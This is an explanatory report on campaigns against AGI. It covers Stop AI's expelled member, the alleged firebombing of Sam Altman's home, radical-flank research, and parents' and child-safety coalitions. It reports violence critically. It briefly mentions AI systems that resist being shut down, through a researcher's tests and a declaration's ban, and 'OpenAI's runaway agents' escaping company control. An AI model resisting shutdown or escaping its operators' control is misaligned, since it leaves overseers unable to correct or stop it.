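That autumn Stop AI elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who thought talking only about extinction frightened people into doing nothing. Kirchner disagreed. According to Hall's account in Morgan, Kirchner stormed out of a planning meeting in November, came back to ask for access to the group's money and, when Hall refused, hit him several times in the head. Hall says Kirchner told him "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Kirchner later apologised, but the group expelled him, and he disappeared.

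A member of Stop AI then warned the police. On 21 November OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to shelter in place because callers had said Kirchner was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people", Goldman reports. In a more cautious public statement the next day, the group said his behaviour had made members fear he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. Members of Stop AI have said they don't know of any specific threats.

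No court has ruled on any of this. A judge issued a warrant for Kirchner's arrest on the day of the lockdown, but only because he had missed a hearing about the blockades. Nobody in Stop AI had seen him by the time Kaufmyn's trial opened in 2026. Friends told Morgan that Kirchner had been under great stress and could not stop thinking that AI might harm his sister.

Stop AI reaffirmed its commitment to non-violence. PauseAI condemned Kirchner's actions and said it had no affiliation with him, which is consistent with Elmore having removed him earlier.

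### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail over the fence of Altman's house in San Francisco. About an hour later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break the glass doors with a chair. Prosecutors say he told security guards he wanted to burn the building down and kill everyone inside. They also say he was carrying a document with the names and addresses of AI executives, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026) described a manifesto warning that AI would cause humanity's extinction.

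Moreno-Gama faces state and federal charges, including attempted murder, and has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer says he had acute psychosis at the time and is now receiving treatment. His diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, in which a court orders treatment instead of continuing the prosecution, but in July his defence was not asking for it. On 8 July a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial. As of 8 July, no court had ruled on whether he did it.

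The police have also considered whether he had help. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that they were looking for a young woman who had called his hotel two days before the attack to request a late checkout for him. The call is a reason to speak to her, but it is very thin evidence of a conspiracy. Two days after the attack, police arrested two other people over a gunshot near Altman's property, but it was unclear whether they were aiming at Altman.

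PauseAI and Stop AI, whose public forums Moreno-Gama had used, both condemned the attack. He joined PauseAI's chat server, which is open to anyone, about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. PauseAI says that none explicitly called for violence. One, from December 2025, read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Elmore said that he went no further in the process for new volunteers and had no official role. She also said that the server is separate from the channels her American group uses to organise.

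He introduced himself on Stop AI's forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. The moderators said yes, and he stopped posting, several months before the attack.

From what is public, both groups are right that he wasn't one of them. He posted only 34 messages in two years. But the messages show that he was reading what campaigners wrote, and his question to Stop AI was a warning sign. Banning violent talk protects a forum, but it does little for the person asking or for anyone he might hurt. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that the attack made the group's work more important, because it could "give people something other than violence to do". That may be true for some people, but Kirchner had as much non-violent organising to do as anyone in the movement.

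### Do radicals help the moderates?

A movement's most extreme members can affect support for its moderates, which social scientists call the radical flank effect. Radicals might make the moderates look reasonable, or they might discredit everyone who shares their cause.

In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested how radical groups affect support for moderate ones. In two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, people read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement and another group whose tactics and aims the researchers varied. Participants supported the moderates more when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, but radical aims did not have this effect. The description of the moderates never changed, so they probably gained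 support because they seemed less extreme by comparison.

A second study looked at a real protest, in which the British climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for several days in November 2022. *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), by Markus Ostarek, Simpson and two colleagues, used YouGov surveys of 1,415 people taken before and after the protest. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much milder group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to show larger increases. The effect is small, and the study had no comparison group that hadn't heard about the protest. A United Nations climate summit was also in the news at the time and could account for some of the rise.

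Neither result shows that radical tactics help a cause overall. In earlier experiments, published as *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protests reduced support for the movement behind them. The findings are compatible, since a blockade could make people like Friends of the Earth a bit more and the climate movement a bit less.

The benefit probably does not carry over to AI. The contrast only works if people can tell the groups apart. Friends of the Earth had been famous in Britain for decades, while many Americans probably first heard of PauseAI in an article about a firebombing that also mentioned a group with nearly the same name. The studies also measured support for organisations, but PauseAI needs support for a treaty. And reading about an invented group that breaks windows is very different from watching news of an attempt to burn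 down a real person's home.

The harm from the April attack is easier to see. Elmore was flying to Washington to prepare a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when it happened, and when she landed she was asked whether her group was connected to it. Goldman quotes her as feeling "really smeared". PauseAI says much of its structure exists to stop a mass movement from drifting or polarising, and it vets volunteers and controls its messaging closely. Those rules can keep a violent person out of the organisation, but they can't stop news coverage from linking it to an attack.

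Stop AI's blockades and the hunger strikes have probably been too small to affect national opinion in either direction, though nobody seems to have measured their effect.

### Do warnings of extinction invite violence?

After the attack, some people online blamed "AI doomers" in general. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, makes a more careful version of the argument. She accepts that Elmore never advocates violence, but says that young, anxious people looking for a purpose don't need an explicit instruction. If prominent figures such as Eliezer Yudkowsky keep telling people that the end is near, she argues, nobody should be surprised when a follower is "driven to extreme action".

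The argument has some support from inside the movement. After Kirchner vanished, Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, publicly asked people to stop saying that AGI may kill everyone by 2027. Kaufmyn has said she worries that anxiety about a coming catastrophe led to Kirchner's disappearance. In a statement on Stop AI's page for a press conference, Kirchner compared letting OpenAI build superintelligence to allowing the murder of people he loved. Most people think force is justified to stop a murder, so the comparison suggests that force against OpenAI would be justified too, a conclusion Stop AI says it rejects.

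Campaigners reply, with good reason, that violence would not work. A halt requires laws in several countries, and probably an agreement between the United States and China. Attacking one chief executive would leave every data centre running and make voters and legislators less willing to listen. So even someone who fully believes the warnings has a strong practical reason to stay peaceful, as well as the moral one. But this argument can only persuade people who are thinking clearly. If Moreno-Gama was in acute psychosis, as his lawyer says, no argument about strategy would have stopped him.

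But psychosis also weakens the case against the campaigners. People in that state can become fixated on almost anything, and a man who had never heard of AI risk might have attacked someone else for another reason. Two troubled young men are far too few to show whether the warnings made them dangerous or only gave them something to fixate on.

Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of groups that want AI regulated or paused. He distinguishes these groups from those that want to destroy technology by force, and argues that ignoring people's fears is the greater danger. His example is the Luddites, English textile workers who turned to violence after nobody heard their complaints about machines. This seems right as a warning to politicians, but it doesn't really answer Weiss-Blatt, who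 objects to what campaigners tell people rather than to campaigning itself.

Much of the dispute depends on whether the warnings are true. If AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, staying silent to avoid provoking a few unstable people would be a terrible mistake. If the chance is negligible, the warnings put people such as Altman at risk for nothing. Either way, campaigners can stop giving dates that the evidence doesn't support and stop describing engineers as murderers.

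Stop AI has softened its message somewhat. In November 2025 Kaufmyn was talking about extinction in one to three years, but a few months later he told Morgan that "we don't want the message to be all doom". At a vigil outside City Hall, the group's last public event of 2025, members prayed for the people who work at AI companies, and one called those people's lives "sacred".

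## Which parents' and family groups campaign against AGI itself?

Hardly any parents have organised against AGI as parents, although they seem like natural recruits. There are millions of them, they care what the world will be like in twenty years, and critics would struggle to accuse them of protecting an investment. The closest thing to a parents' campaign is a podcast that a small media charity in Baltimore designed for parents. Several other organisations advertise to parents, recruit them or give them a platform as part of a broader campaign.

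| Organisation or project | Who runs it | What it asks for | Where parents come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Risk Network and its charity, GuardRailNow | John Sherman, a former journalist | Safety rules, won through public pressure | The intended audience of one programme, *Unsafe Mode* |
| Humans in Control | Jon Warnow, a climate campaigner | An international agreement not to build AI that people can't control | One of several groups it recruits |
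| Protect What's Human | The Future of Life Institute | AI regulation | The audience for its advertisements, with a bereaved mother as one of its voices |
| Parents RISE! | An advocacy group | Signed a declaration that includes a prohibition on superintelligence | Speaks for parents, mostly on other subjects |

### John Sherman's podcast

Sherman worked as an investigative journalist and then made commercial films. He won a Peabody Award, a major American broadcasting prize. In late 2023 he read about the risk of extinction from AI, became alarmed and started a podcast for what he calls regular people. The podcast, The AI Risk Network's *For Humanity*, is by its own description "solely about the threat of human extinction from AGI". It had more than 150,000 YouTube subscribers after 18 months and reached its 84th episode in May 2026.

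Sherman is more pessimistic than most of the insiders he cites. In April 2026 he put the chance of catastrophe within two to five years at 75 to 80 percent, while the best-known estimates from inside the industry run from about 10 to 25 percent. According to the podcast's description, the makers of AI "openly admit" their work could kill everyone in as little as two to ten years. Some do say so, but a parent who heard only this podcast would probably think they were more certain than they are.

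### The plan to use "parental instinct"

In May 2025 the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, hired Sherman as its Director of Public Engagement. Its announcement, *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, described plans for new podcasts that would "tap into humor, parental instinct, and other powerful avenues" to reach people outside universities and government. The Center also planned emotional video advertisements, work with influencers and partnerships with local groups.

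Sherman wanted families to discuss extinction at the kitchen table, and said that anyone who could talk about AI risk at home was "already part of the solution". Talking at home takes very little effort for a busy parent, which should help with recruitment. But legislators don't hear these conversations, and PauseAI's experience suggests that they act when constituents write to them or show up in person.

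In the same announcement, he described the danger much less gently, saying that extinction meant "quite literally your family and everyone you know and love, slaughtered".

The Center soon fired Sherman, according to a post by Liron Shapira, the host of *Doom Debates*, that a user called dirk relayed on the Effective Altruism Forum. The reason given was Sherman's claim that members of the public would try to destroy AI labs if they understood how great the risk was. Another user wrote that critics had circulated a compilation of clips from his show.

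This account is second-hand, but the dates are consistent with it. The AI Risk Network still introduced Sherman as the Center's director in an episode dated 12 May 2025. In a notice written before mid-July, the network called him its own president and didn't mention the Center, so he probably lost the post within about two months of the episode.

Forum users disagreed about whether he deserved to. Some thought the Center had given in to a pressure campaign, and one argued that Sherman's remarks were reasonable in context, given the stakes he was describing. Another thought public speakers should consider how their most troubled listeners might take such remarks. Others replied that Sherman had never called for violence, and that predicting an attack is very different from encouraging one.

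Both sides have a point, and appealing to parental instinct makes the problem worse. If a broadcaster tells parents that a company is about to kill their children, some will wonder what they are allowed to do about it. A campaign that makes this appeal needs to offer them something peaceful that could plausibly work, and talking about it over dinner is hardly enough.

The Center for AI Safety still wanted a popular audience. In June 2026 it appointed Rochelle Nadhiri, a communications strategist and former executive at Robinhood and Meta, as Head of Public Engagement (Center for AI Safety, 2026). Her job is to turn research into "narratives that reach and move audiences beyond the technical community". This is close to Sherman's assignment, but a corporate communications executive is a safer choice than a podcaster with dozens of hours of unscripted conversation online.

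### *Unsafe Mode* and the network behind it

Sherman carried on without the Center. He planned to relaunch his YouTube channel, which already had over 200,000 subscribers, as The AI Risk Network on 16 July 2025. The network announced five podcasts for that summer, including one for comedians and another about whether AI might be conscious. It presented its base in Baltimore as an advantage over rivals in "the bubbles of SF, DC and London".

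*Unsafe Mode* was The AI Risk Network's programme for parents. The recruitment notice *Co-Host, Unsafe Mode* described hour-long conversations, every two weeks, for "moms and dads trying to understand what runaway AI means for their families". The subjects would include deepfakes, social media, school and the future of work. The network wanted a parent to co-host, unpaid, for one or two hours a week. Applicants didn't have to be experts but had to be "gravely concerned about AI extinction risk".

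So parents would have come for help with problems they already had and heard about them from someone mainly worried about extinction. That could work as outreach if the presenters were open about it. What they would have told parents to do is less clear. The network promised potential donors that it would offer "practical safety steps for families". Such steps exist for deepfakes and social media, but no household precaution protects a child from a superintelligence. At some point the presenters would have had to turn from advice to politics, and the notice didn't explain how.

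It is unclear whether *Unsafe Mode* was ever released. A staff member later wrote that the network was producing four shows, one fewer than planned, but she didn't name them.

GuardRailNow, the charity that runs the network, appeals explicitly to families, saying it wants people to understand how AI could affect "every child, every family, every life". The network says that companies are making AI stronger instead of safer and that this "has to stop", but the charity asks supporters only to encourage leaders to adopt "common-sense AI safety measures". It does not specify whether that means a pause, a ban or safety tests.

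The AI Risk Network is a small operation. Its fundraising page lists six people, most of whom make or manage content, and reports $198,728 in total donations. The Center for AI Safety gave $160,000 of that, about 80 percent. The page doesn't date the donations, so the Center may have given the money before it fired Sherman. One individual gave $25,000, and other private donors gave less than $14,000 between them.

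The network cost about $50,000 a month to run, so all the money it had raised would have lasted four months. In *Stand With Us In The Fight To Prevent Human Extinction*, Sherman asked the public for another $300,000. The appeal raised $250, from one donor.

The number of people watching is also uncertain. One visitor to the fundraising page noticed that other channels they followed had about twenty times as many likes for the same number of views, and asked whether the network had bought its audience. The network replied that it had recently "prioritized reach" and that likes vary a lot between channels. It had already said that donations would help pay for advertising. Advertising is a legitimate way to find new viewers and would explain the pattern, but people who see a video through advertising are less likely to care about it than people who chose to watch it.

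By 2026 Sherman was using *For Humanity* to seek support from a different group. Between April and June, Sherman interviewed a documentary director, a manager at a company that installs electrical equipment in data centres, a researcher who tests whether AI systems resist being switched off, and Elena Schlossberg, who has fought data centres in Virginia for 12 years. Sherman asked Schlossberg how people at one of her meetings would react to ten minutes on extinction. Schlossberg had never heard the full argument. She doubted that AI would become self-aware, but thought it could make a catastrophic mistake, and she agreed that companies should slow down.

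People like Schlossberg have an advantage over an audience of worried parents because they already have organisations, regular meetings and some victories. Children still came up in the interviews. Jon Billow, the equipment manager, hoped to tell his grandchildren that his generation had fitted the seat belts while the car was moving because it knew who was in the back.

### Organisations that recruit or feature parents

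Humans in Control has the clearest demand about advanced AI of any group that deliberately recruits parents. Its stated ultimate aim is "a verifiable international agreement to not build AI we cannot control". This would permit AGI if somebody learned to control it, so it is closer to PauseAI's conditional pause than to Stop AI's permanent ban. The group wants parents who can give regular time and run programmes themselves, but it also wants students and people from small towns for the same work, and it speaks for all of them as voters.

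The Future of Life Institute has spent far more on reaching parents than anyone else in the movement. The National (2026) reported in February that the institute was funding an $8 million advertising campaign called Protect What's Human. That is about forty times what The AI Risk Network had raised in total. In one advertisement, a narrator asks whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates "that shaped us", and says machines cannot raise children.

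The advertisement describes a loss that parents can picture without knowing about AI research. Chatbots that already exist could cause it by replacing a child's friends and mentors, and the campaign asks for regulation of AI in general. The institute itself wants to prohibit superintelligence, but someone could agree with the whole advertisement without ever having considered that idea.

When it launched the campaign, the Future of Life Institute quoted Megan Garcia, who brought the first American lawsuit against an AI chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide. She said that AI had "invaded our homes and children's lives" and that families, teachers and doctors should care for children instead of machines built to attract clicks. Garcia is describing something that happened to her family, which gives her an authority that campaigners against AGI lack. But her complaint is about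 a product that was already on sale, so it would be wrong to treat her as a spokeswoman for halting AGI.

Some parents' organisations have formally supported a halt without making it their main work. Parents RISE! signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a broad statement that includes a call to prohibit superintelligence. The American Federation of Teachers and the conservative Institute for Family Studies signed it too. The declaration also covers the well-being of children and families, which is probably what attracted most of these groups. Signing it means they don't object to the prohibition, but it isn't evidence that any of them would spend its own money or its members' time on it.

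The Safe AI for Children Alliance (SAIFCA) publishes a newsletter for parents under the slogan "Building a safe AI future", according to a directory entry for the group. A safe future could mean safer chatbots or no AGI at all, so neither the slogan nor the group's name shows that it campaigns against AGI. Fairplay, a child advocacy group in Boston, wants a moratorium only on AI products for schoolchildren, Fortune (2026) reported.

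No well-known parents' group has made stopping AGI its main purpose, and none has yet emerged in response to the September 2026 warnings. A parents' group here means one whose members joined because they are parents and whose leaders answer to those members. PauseAI and ControlAI don't fit that definition, though many of the people who lead the campaigns against AGI presumably have children.

### A mother's reaction to the September warnings

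The warnings did reach parents. On 28 September 2026, less than three weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation posts, CNN published *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026), a report on parents who had begun to wonder whether AI would end humanity before their children grew up.

Molly Kinder, a 46-year-old mother of three in Washington, saw the posts on her phone while walking home from the school run, and she cleared her schedule. "I immediately reacted to it as a mother," she told CNN. She said that her main task since having children had been to keep them alive, "just like any animal".

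Kinder's reaction isn't evidence of how ordinary parents felt, because she knew far more about AI than most of them and already had a professional reason to follow the news about it. She had been a researcher at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, and had left to found an organisation that works on AI's effect on jobs.

Kinder had studied AI's power to disrupt society but had not felt this kind of fear until that morning, so knowing about AI was not enough to produce it. She seems to have reacted differently this time because people inside the companies said they were afraid, and because she read this moments after leaving her child. Organisers who appeal to parents hope to lead them to make the same connection between warnings about AI and their own children.

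Starting a campaign also takes more than a strong reaction. Kinder already had an organisation, contacts and a job that let her clear her schedule. A parent who felt the same fear but had none of these would have had to choose between a general campaign such as PauseAI, a petition and a podcast.

### Why do organisers turn to parents?

One reason is that earlier methods didn't reach the public. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI told The Philadelphia Inquirer that there was a "massive awareness gap", after a decade in which donors had mainly courted elites. The Seismic Foundation found that people rank extinction last among their worries about AI, which suggests that more information about extinction might not help much by itself. A message about children appeals to a concern people already have.

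Parents are also easy to organise in principle. PauseAI's organisers believe that people join protests mainly when their friends do, and parents of young children see one another at school every morning. Nobody has seriously tried to use those networks against AGI. Sherman's programmes would reach parents individually, through a screen.

Appealing to mothers in particular has a drawback. Reshma Saujani, who founded Girls Who Code, argues that opponents dismiss politically active mothers as privileged and emotional, which she calls the modern version of "hysterical". Campaigners who warn of extinction already face that accusation. In response, Saujani lists mothers' movements that she considers successful, including Mothers Against Drunk Driving. Her list doesn't establish how much the mothers contributed to each result, which is usually difficult to determine.

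The most relevant precedent is Women Strike for Peace, because its members were also trying to stop a dangerous technology through an international agreement. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Dagmar Wilson, an illustrator of children's books in Washington, called her friends, and they called theirs. On 1 November women in about 60 American cities left their homes and jobs for a day to protest. The organisers said 50,000 women took part.

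The women's best argument was that nuclear explosions were contaminating milk with strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body treats like calcium. It fell on pastures where cows grazed, and settled in the bones and teeth of children who drank the milk. Researchers in St Louis had been asking parents to send in baby teeth, and the first results, also published in November 1961, showed that strontium-90 levels in the teeth had risen sharply during the 1950s.

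In December 1962 a congressional committee summoned members of the movement to ask them about communist infiltration. Women, some with babies, filled the room and applauded the witnesses. Newspapers mocked the congressmen. Being mothers protected the witnesses from an accusation that had ruined other activists, so the maternal identity that Saujani's opponents ridicule can also be a defence.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in August 1963 that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. When President Kennedy presented it to the public, he said that "the malformation of even one baby" should concern everyone. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, later gave Women Strike for Peace, the anti-nuclear group SANE and the chemist Linus Pauling much of the credit for moving Kennedy towards the treaty. Amy Swerdlow, a historian who had been active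 in the movement, records this in her history of it.

That is unusually good evidence of a protest movement's influence, because it comes from someone who advised the president on the decision, but it doesn't show that the women were decisive. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments in October 1962, and both had recently finished large series of tests. The mothers probably made a treaty more attractive to a president who had other reasons to want one.

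Campaigners against AGI would find parts of this hard to repeat. Laboratories could measure fallout in children's teeth that hadn't been there a generation earlier, so mothers didn't have to trust a forecast to know their children had been exposed. The claim that AGI will kill children is a prediction, and experts disagree about it. Parents such as Garcia can point to harm that has already happened, but it was caused by a chatbot, not AGI.

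The women were also asking governments to stop something governments were doing. Kennedy could end American atmospheric tests with an order, and hardly anyone's daily life got worse when the tests stopped. Companies build frontier AI, and many parents use their products at work or to help with homework, so a halt would mean they give up improvements to products they like.

Verification was easier too. Other countries could detect an atmospheric explosion from thousands of miles away. Underground tests were harder to tell apart from earthquakes, the two sides couldn't agree on inspections, and the treaty left underground testing legal. Verifying a treaty on AGI would be more like verifying a ban on underground tests, because the treaty would have to cover research that a few people can do on ordinary computers.

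Women Strike for Peace wanted disarmament. The treaty removed the main source of strontium-90 in children's milk, but both superpowers kept testing underground for decades and built many more weapons. Public interest in nuclear weapons fell once the danger to children was less visible. Anyone who wants to use the same strategy against AGI should worry about a similar result. Parents could win strict rules on chatbots and then stop campaigning, while the companies kept trying to build a superintelligence.

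## Where do child-safety campaigns join the campaign against AGI, and where do they part?

Most parents who campaign on AI worry about products their children already use. They want chatbots out of classrooms, age limits on AI companions (chatbots that act as a friend or partner), and laws that make companies pay when a product hurts a child. Their groups have said almost nothing about AGI. The Future of Life Institute has still sought their support, and some have signed a declaration in favour of both protecting children from manipulative chatbots and prohibiting superintelligence.

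### What the child-safety campaigns want

Fairplay, the Boston child advocacy group, makes the demand that sounds most like PauseAI's. On 16 April 2026 it called for a five-year pause on every generative AI product that pupils use in American and Canadian schools, from pre-kindergarten through high school. According to Fairplay's *Pause GenAI in PreK-12 Schools for 5 Years, Orgs and Experts Say* (2026), 120 organisations and 142 experts signed the call.

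Fairplay's *Coalition of Organizations and Experts Calls for Pause on Generative AI* (2026) sets strict conditions for ending the pause. Companies would have to show that a product improves learning without doing the pupils' thinking for them, and that it has "absolute safety". No product is absolutely safe, so read literally, the conditions would make the five-year pause permanent. Fairplay seems comfortable with this. *Childhood Made by Humans*, the page for its wider campaign, says that if the products fail, schools shouldn't use them at all. PauseAI's proposal also puts the burden of proof on developers.

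Emily Cherkin, who co-wrote the statement, compares AI to an unproven drug, which is also the AGI campaigners' favourite comparison. She told Gioino (2026), in *Doctors and education experts who studied AI's impact on the young*, that parents would be horrified if a children's hospital offered them such a drug and asked for their trust.

But the two groups have very different ideas of what AI is. Fairplay calls "artificial intelligence" a marketing term for automation and quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who says the phrase makes tools sound like "autonomous thinking entities". Bender signed the statement and also co-wrote the 2023 reply that accused the pause letter's supporters of distracting people from present harms. A parent who agrees with her will object to chatbots because they are unreliable and aggressively sold, and will see little reason to fear that one could take over the world.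 Signing Fairplay's statement is therefore no evidence that someone supports a ban on superintelligence, and some signatories probably think the idea is silly.

Fairplay's demand is also much easier to meet, because a school district can stop using a product whether or not China does the same. In July the group published its *Model Moratorium on Generative AI Products in School* (2026), a sample policy with two exceptions. New York City and Los Angeles adopted one-year moratoriums on student use around the start of September, according to Brookings' *3 reasons why 'going slow to go fast' is the right approach* (2026).

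The organisers have a recent victory to copy. ParentMap reported that parents' lobbying had led to school-day phone bans in 23 states. But Leonie Haimson of the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy told Gioino that getting phones out of schools took more than ten years. That is too slow for campaigners who expect superintelligence within a decade.

Mothers Against Media Addiction (MAMA) first focused on social media. Julie Scelfo, a former journalist, founded it in 2024, and by that December it had 28 chapters in 17 states, according to ABC News' *Insider Q&A*. No parents' campaign against AGI has built a local organisation of this kind.

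In March 2026 the group's senior policy director, Elizabeth Mitchell, testified for a bill in the Maryland legislature. Mitchell (2026) described homework cheating, chatbots sold as therapists, and apps that turn a classmate's photo into a fake nude. She wanted lawmakers to treat AI products as they treat cribs and car seats. She also quoted Geoffrey Hinton's worry that nobody could stop "bad actors" from using AI for bad things, and said parents should listen when a product's inventor calls it dangerous.

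AGI campaigners also argue from the inventors' own warnings. Mitchell, though, invoked Hinton only to make a point about misuse. She left out his estimate of the chance of extinction and made no demand about AGI. She may have thought that talk of extinction would sound out of place at a hearing on a state bill, or she may not believe the risk is real.

### The bereaved parents

The best-known witnesses are parents whose children died after long conversations with chatbots. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI over her son's death and later settled out of court, according to Combs's *'Protect what's human'*. In September 2025 she testified to a Senate subcommittee alongside Matthew Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam had died after months of talking to ChatGPT. They wanted Congress to hold the companies accountable for products already on sale. Other parents have since gone to hearings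 in Washington and to state legislatures, according to *Parents Pushing for Stronger Limits on Chatbots* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026).

Garcia has since gone further than most of these parents by endorsing the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which includes a prohibition on superintelligence. Her testimony and lawsuit were about chatbots, so the endorsement shows that she accepts the prohibition, but not that she is campaigning for it.

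### Conservatives who want America to win

The Alliance for a Better Future uses parents' testimony for a cause that conflicts with halting AGI development. It grew out of a group chat of conservative policy experts who came together in the summer of 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters called the proposal an "AI moratorium", roughly the opposite of what Fairplay means by the word. Littlejohn recounts in *Fighting for a Better Future* that the Senate rejected the proposal by 99 votes to 1.

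The alliance launched in late March 2026 with a video of parents testifying to Congress. It expected to spend at least $10 million that year, according to *New AI coalition targets Washington, Big Tech* (Macias, 2026). Its policy council includes people from the Institute for Family Studies and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, but not the Heritage Foundation, which some early reports listed by mistake.

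Brad Littlejohn, who chairs the council, compares technology to a river that engineers can channel but can't stop. The alliance wants age limits on harmful AI companions, and it wants classroom software to be built for learning instead of engagement. It also wants the United States to lead the world in AI. "For America to win the AI race, our AI must be trustworthy," the alliance's chairman, Tim Estes, said in the launch announcement, which appears in Content Engine LLC's *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards*.

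Littlejohn warns against ceding power to "forces beyond democratic control", so some of the alliance's members might come to support limits on superintelligence. But the alliance has not called for a halt to its development, and anyone who thinks technology is unstoppable will find a halt hard to imagine.

Moms for Liberty, a conservative parents' group, is even friendlier to AI. Its chief executive, Tina Descovich, wants clinical trials of AI's effects on children and a ban on AI in mental health services. But in *Artificial Intelligence Is Here for Your Children*, Descovich (2026) also says that AI could help fix American education, and her group has signed a White House pledge to support its use in schools. Parents' groups therefore disagree about whether children should use AI at all, leaving aside the question of AGI.

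### How the Future of Life Institute joins the causes

The institute's advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, began in February 2026. In one advertisement, the narrator mentions teachers and first dates and asks whether children will "be able to think for themselves", a line that would suit a Fairplay campaign. A second advertisement leaves children out and is about the hands that built America, so parents are only one of the institute's intended audiences. The concluding text is a call to "regulate AI".

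Hardin (2026) reported in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* that the $8 million campaign was running in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. All five states had Senate elections that November.

In July the Future of Life Institute offered state legislators a model bill, the *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026). The bill covers conversational AI, which the institute says reached children as a tutor, companion and source of emotional support before states had set basic safety standards. The institute promises safeguards that would protect minors and "preserve responsible innovation". The language is mild for an organisation that wants to outlaw the leading AI companies' central project, but it makes sense if the aim is to pass the bill in both liberal and conservative states.

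The campaigns for child safety and against AGI meet in the Pro-Human AI Declaration. In early January 2026, around 90 political and community leaders gathered in a New Orleans hotel without knowing who else was coming, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). They included church leaders, trade unionists, supporters of Donald Trump and people who had worked to draft Bernie Sanders for president. The coalition published the declaration's 33 principles on 4 March.

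Several principles in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) could have come from any child-safety group. They would bar companies from exploiting children's emotional attachment to a chatbot or stunting their growth, and would require companies to test chatbots before release for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts. Other principles come from the AGI campaigns. One would prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and public support, nearly the same two conditions as in the Statement on Superintelligence. The declaration would also forbid systems that copy themselves, improve themselves without human control or resist being shut down. One clause covers both causes by calling for criminal penalties for executives responsible for banned products aimed at children or for AI that causes catastrophic harm.

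About 300 organisations had signed by December 2026. The total slightly overstates the coalition's strength, because some names appear twice and many signatories are tiny businesses. The American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which also signed, have much more political influence. The parents' organisations include Parents RISE! and Garcia's Blessed Mother Family Foundation. PauseAI and ControlAI signed too.

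Three of the most prominent child-safety campaigns, Fairplay, MAMA and the Alliance for a Better Future, haven't endorsed the declaration that was meant to unite the causes, perhaps because nobody asked them. But at least three of the organisations behind Fairplay's school statement did sign, including Smartphone Free Childhood US. The Institute for Family Studies belongs to both the declaration's coalition and the Alliance for a Better Future, which wants America to win the AI race.

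| Campaign or text | What it would restrict | Main method | AGI or superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairplay | Generative AI that pupils use in school | Five-year pause, then independent vetting | No demand in its school statement |
| Mothers Against Media Addiction | AI products and social media that reach children | Product-safety laws | No demand in its Maryland testimony |
| Megan Garcia | Chatbots that harm children | Lawsuits and company accountability | Has endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration |
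| Alliance for a Better Future | AI companions and classroom AI | Age limits and liability, with states free to legislate | No call for a halt; wants America to lead |
| Protect What's Human | AI in general | Unspecified regulation | No halt in its slogan |
| Safe AI for Kids Act | Conversational AI that minors use | State safety standards | Outside its stated purpose |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration | Manipulative chatbots and superintelligence | Testing, liability and a prohibition | Prohibited until both conditions hold |
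| PauseAI, for comparison | Training of frontier AI | An international treaty | Paused until safe and under democratic control |

### What each side gains and risks

Child safety brings the AGI campaigns members and allies they would have struggled to recruit with warnings about extinction. The Future of Life Institute reported that a one-day assembly in Washington, which built on the declaration, drew more than 650 leaders and advocates, about seven times as many as had met in New Orleans. The campaigns also gain witnesses. A mother's account of her son's death is much harder for a legislator to dismiss as speculation than a forecast about superintelligence.

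The campaign against AGI brings the child-safety campaigns money, staff and people who habitually worry about the next product. Looking ahead matters because a law written around the chatbots of 2026 could be out of date within a couple of years. Mitchell's main complaint was that lawmakers had let social media spread before checking that it was safe, and she begged them not to repeat the mistake.

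Both sides also want states to be free to regulate AI. Parents have been winning in state legislatures, and the AGI campaigners have little hope of strong federal rules soon. This shared interest may hold the coalition together better than any principle in the declaration. The coalition also needs as many allies as it can get, because a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had $100 million to spend against strict AI rules, according to The Daily Signal. By comparison, the institute's advertisements and the alliance's minimum budget total about $18 million.

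Events have also brought the causes closer. Brookings lists OpenAI's runaway agents and Meta's harmful products among the reasons parents distrust technology companies. Although the agents had nothing to do with schools, a parent deciding whether to trust a company with a child's education may reasonably care that it lost control of its own software.

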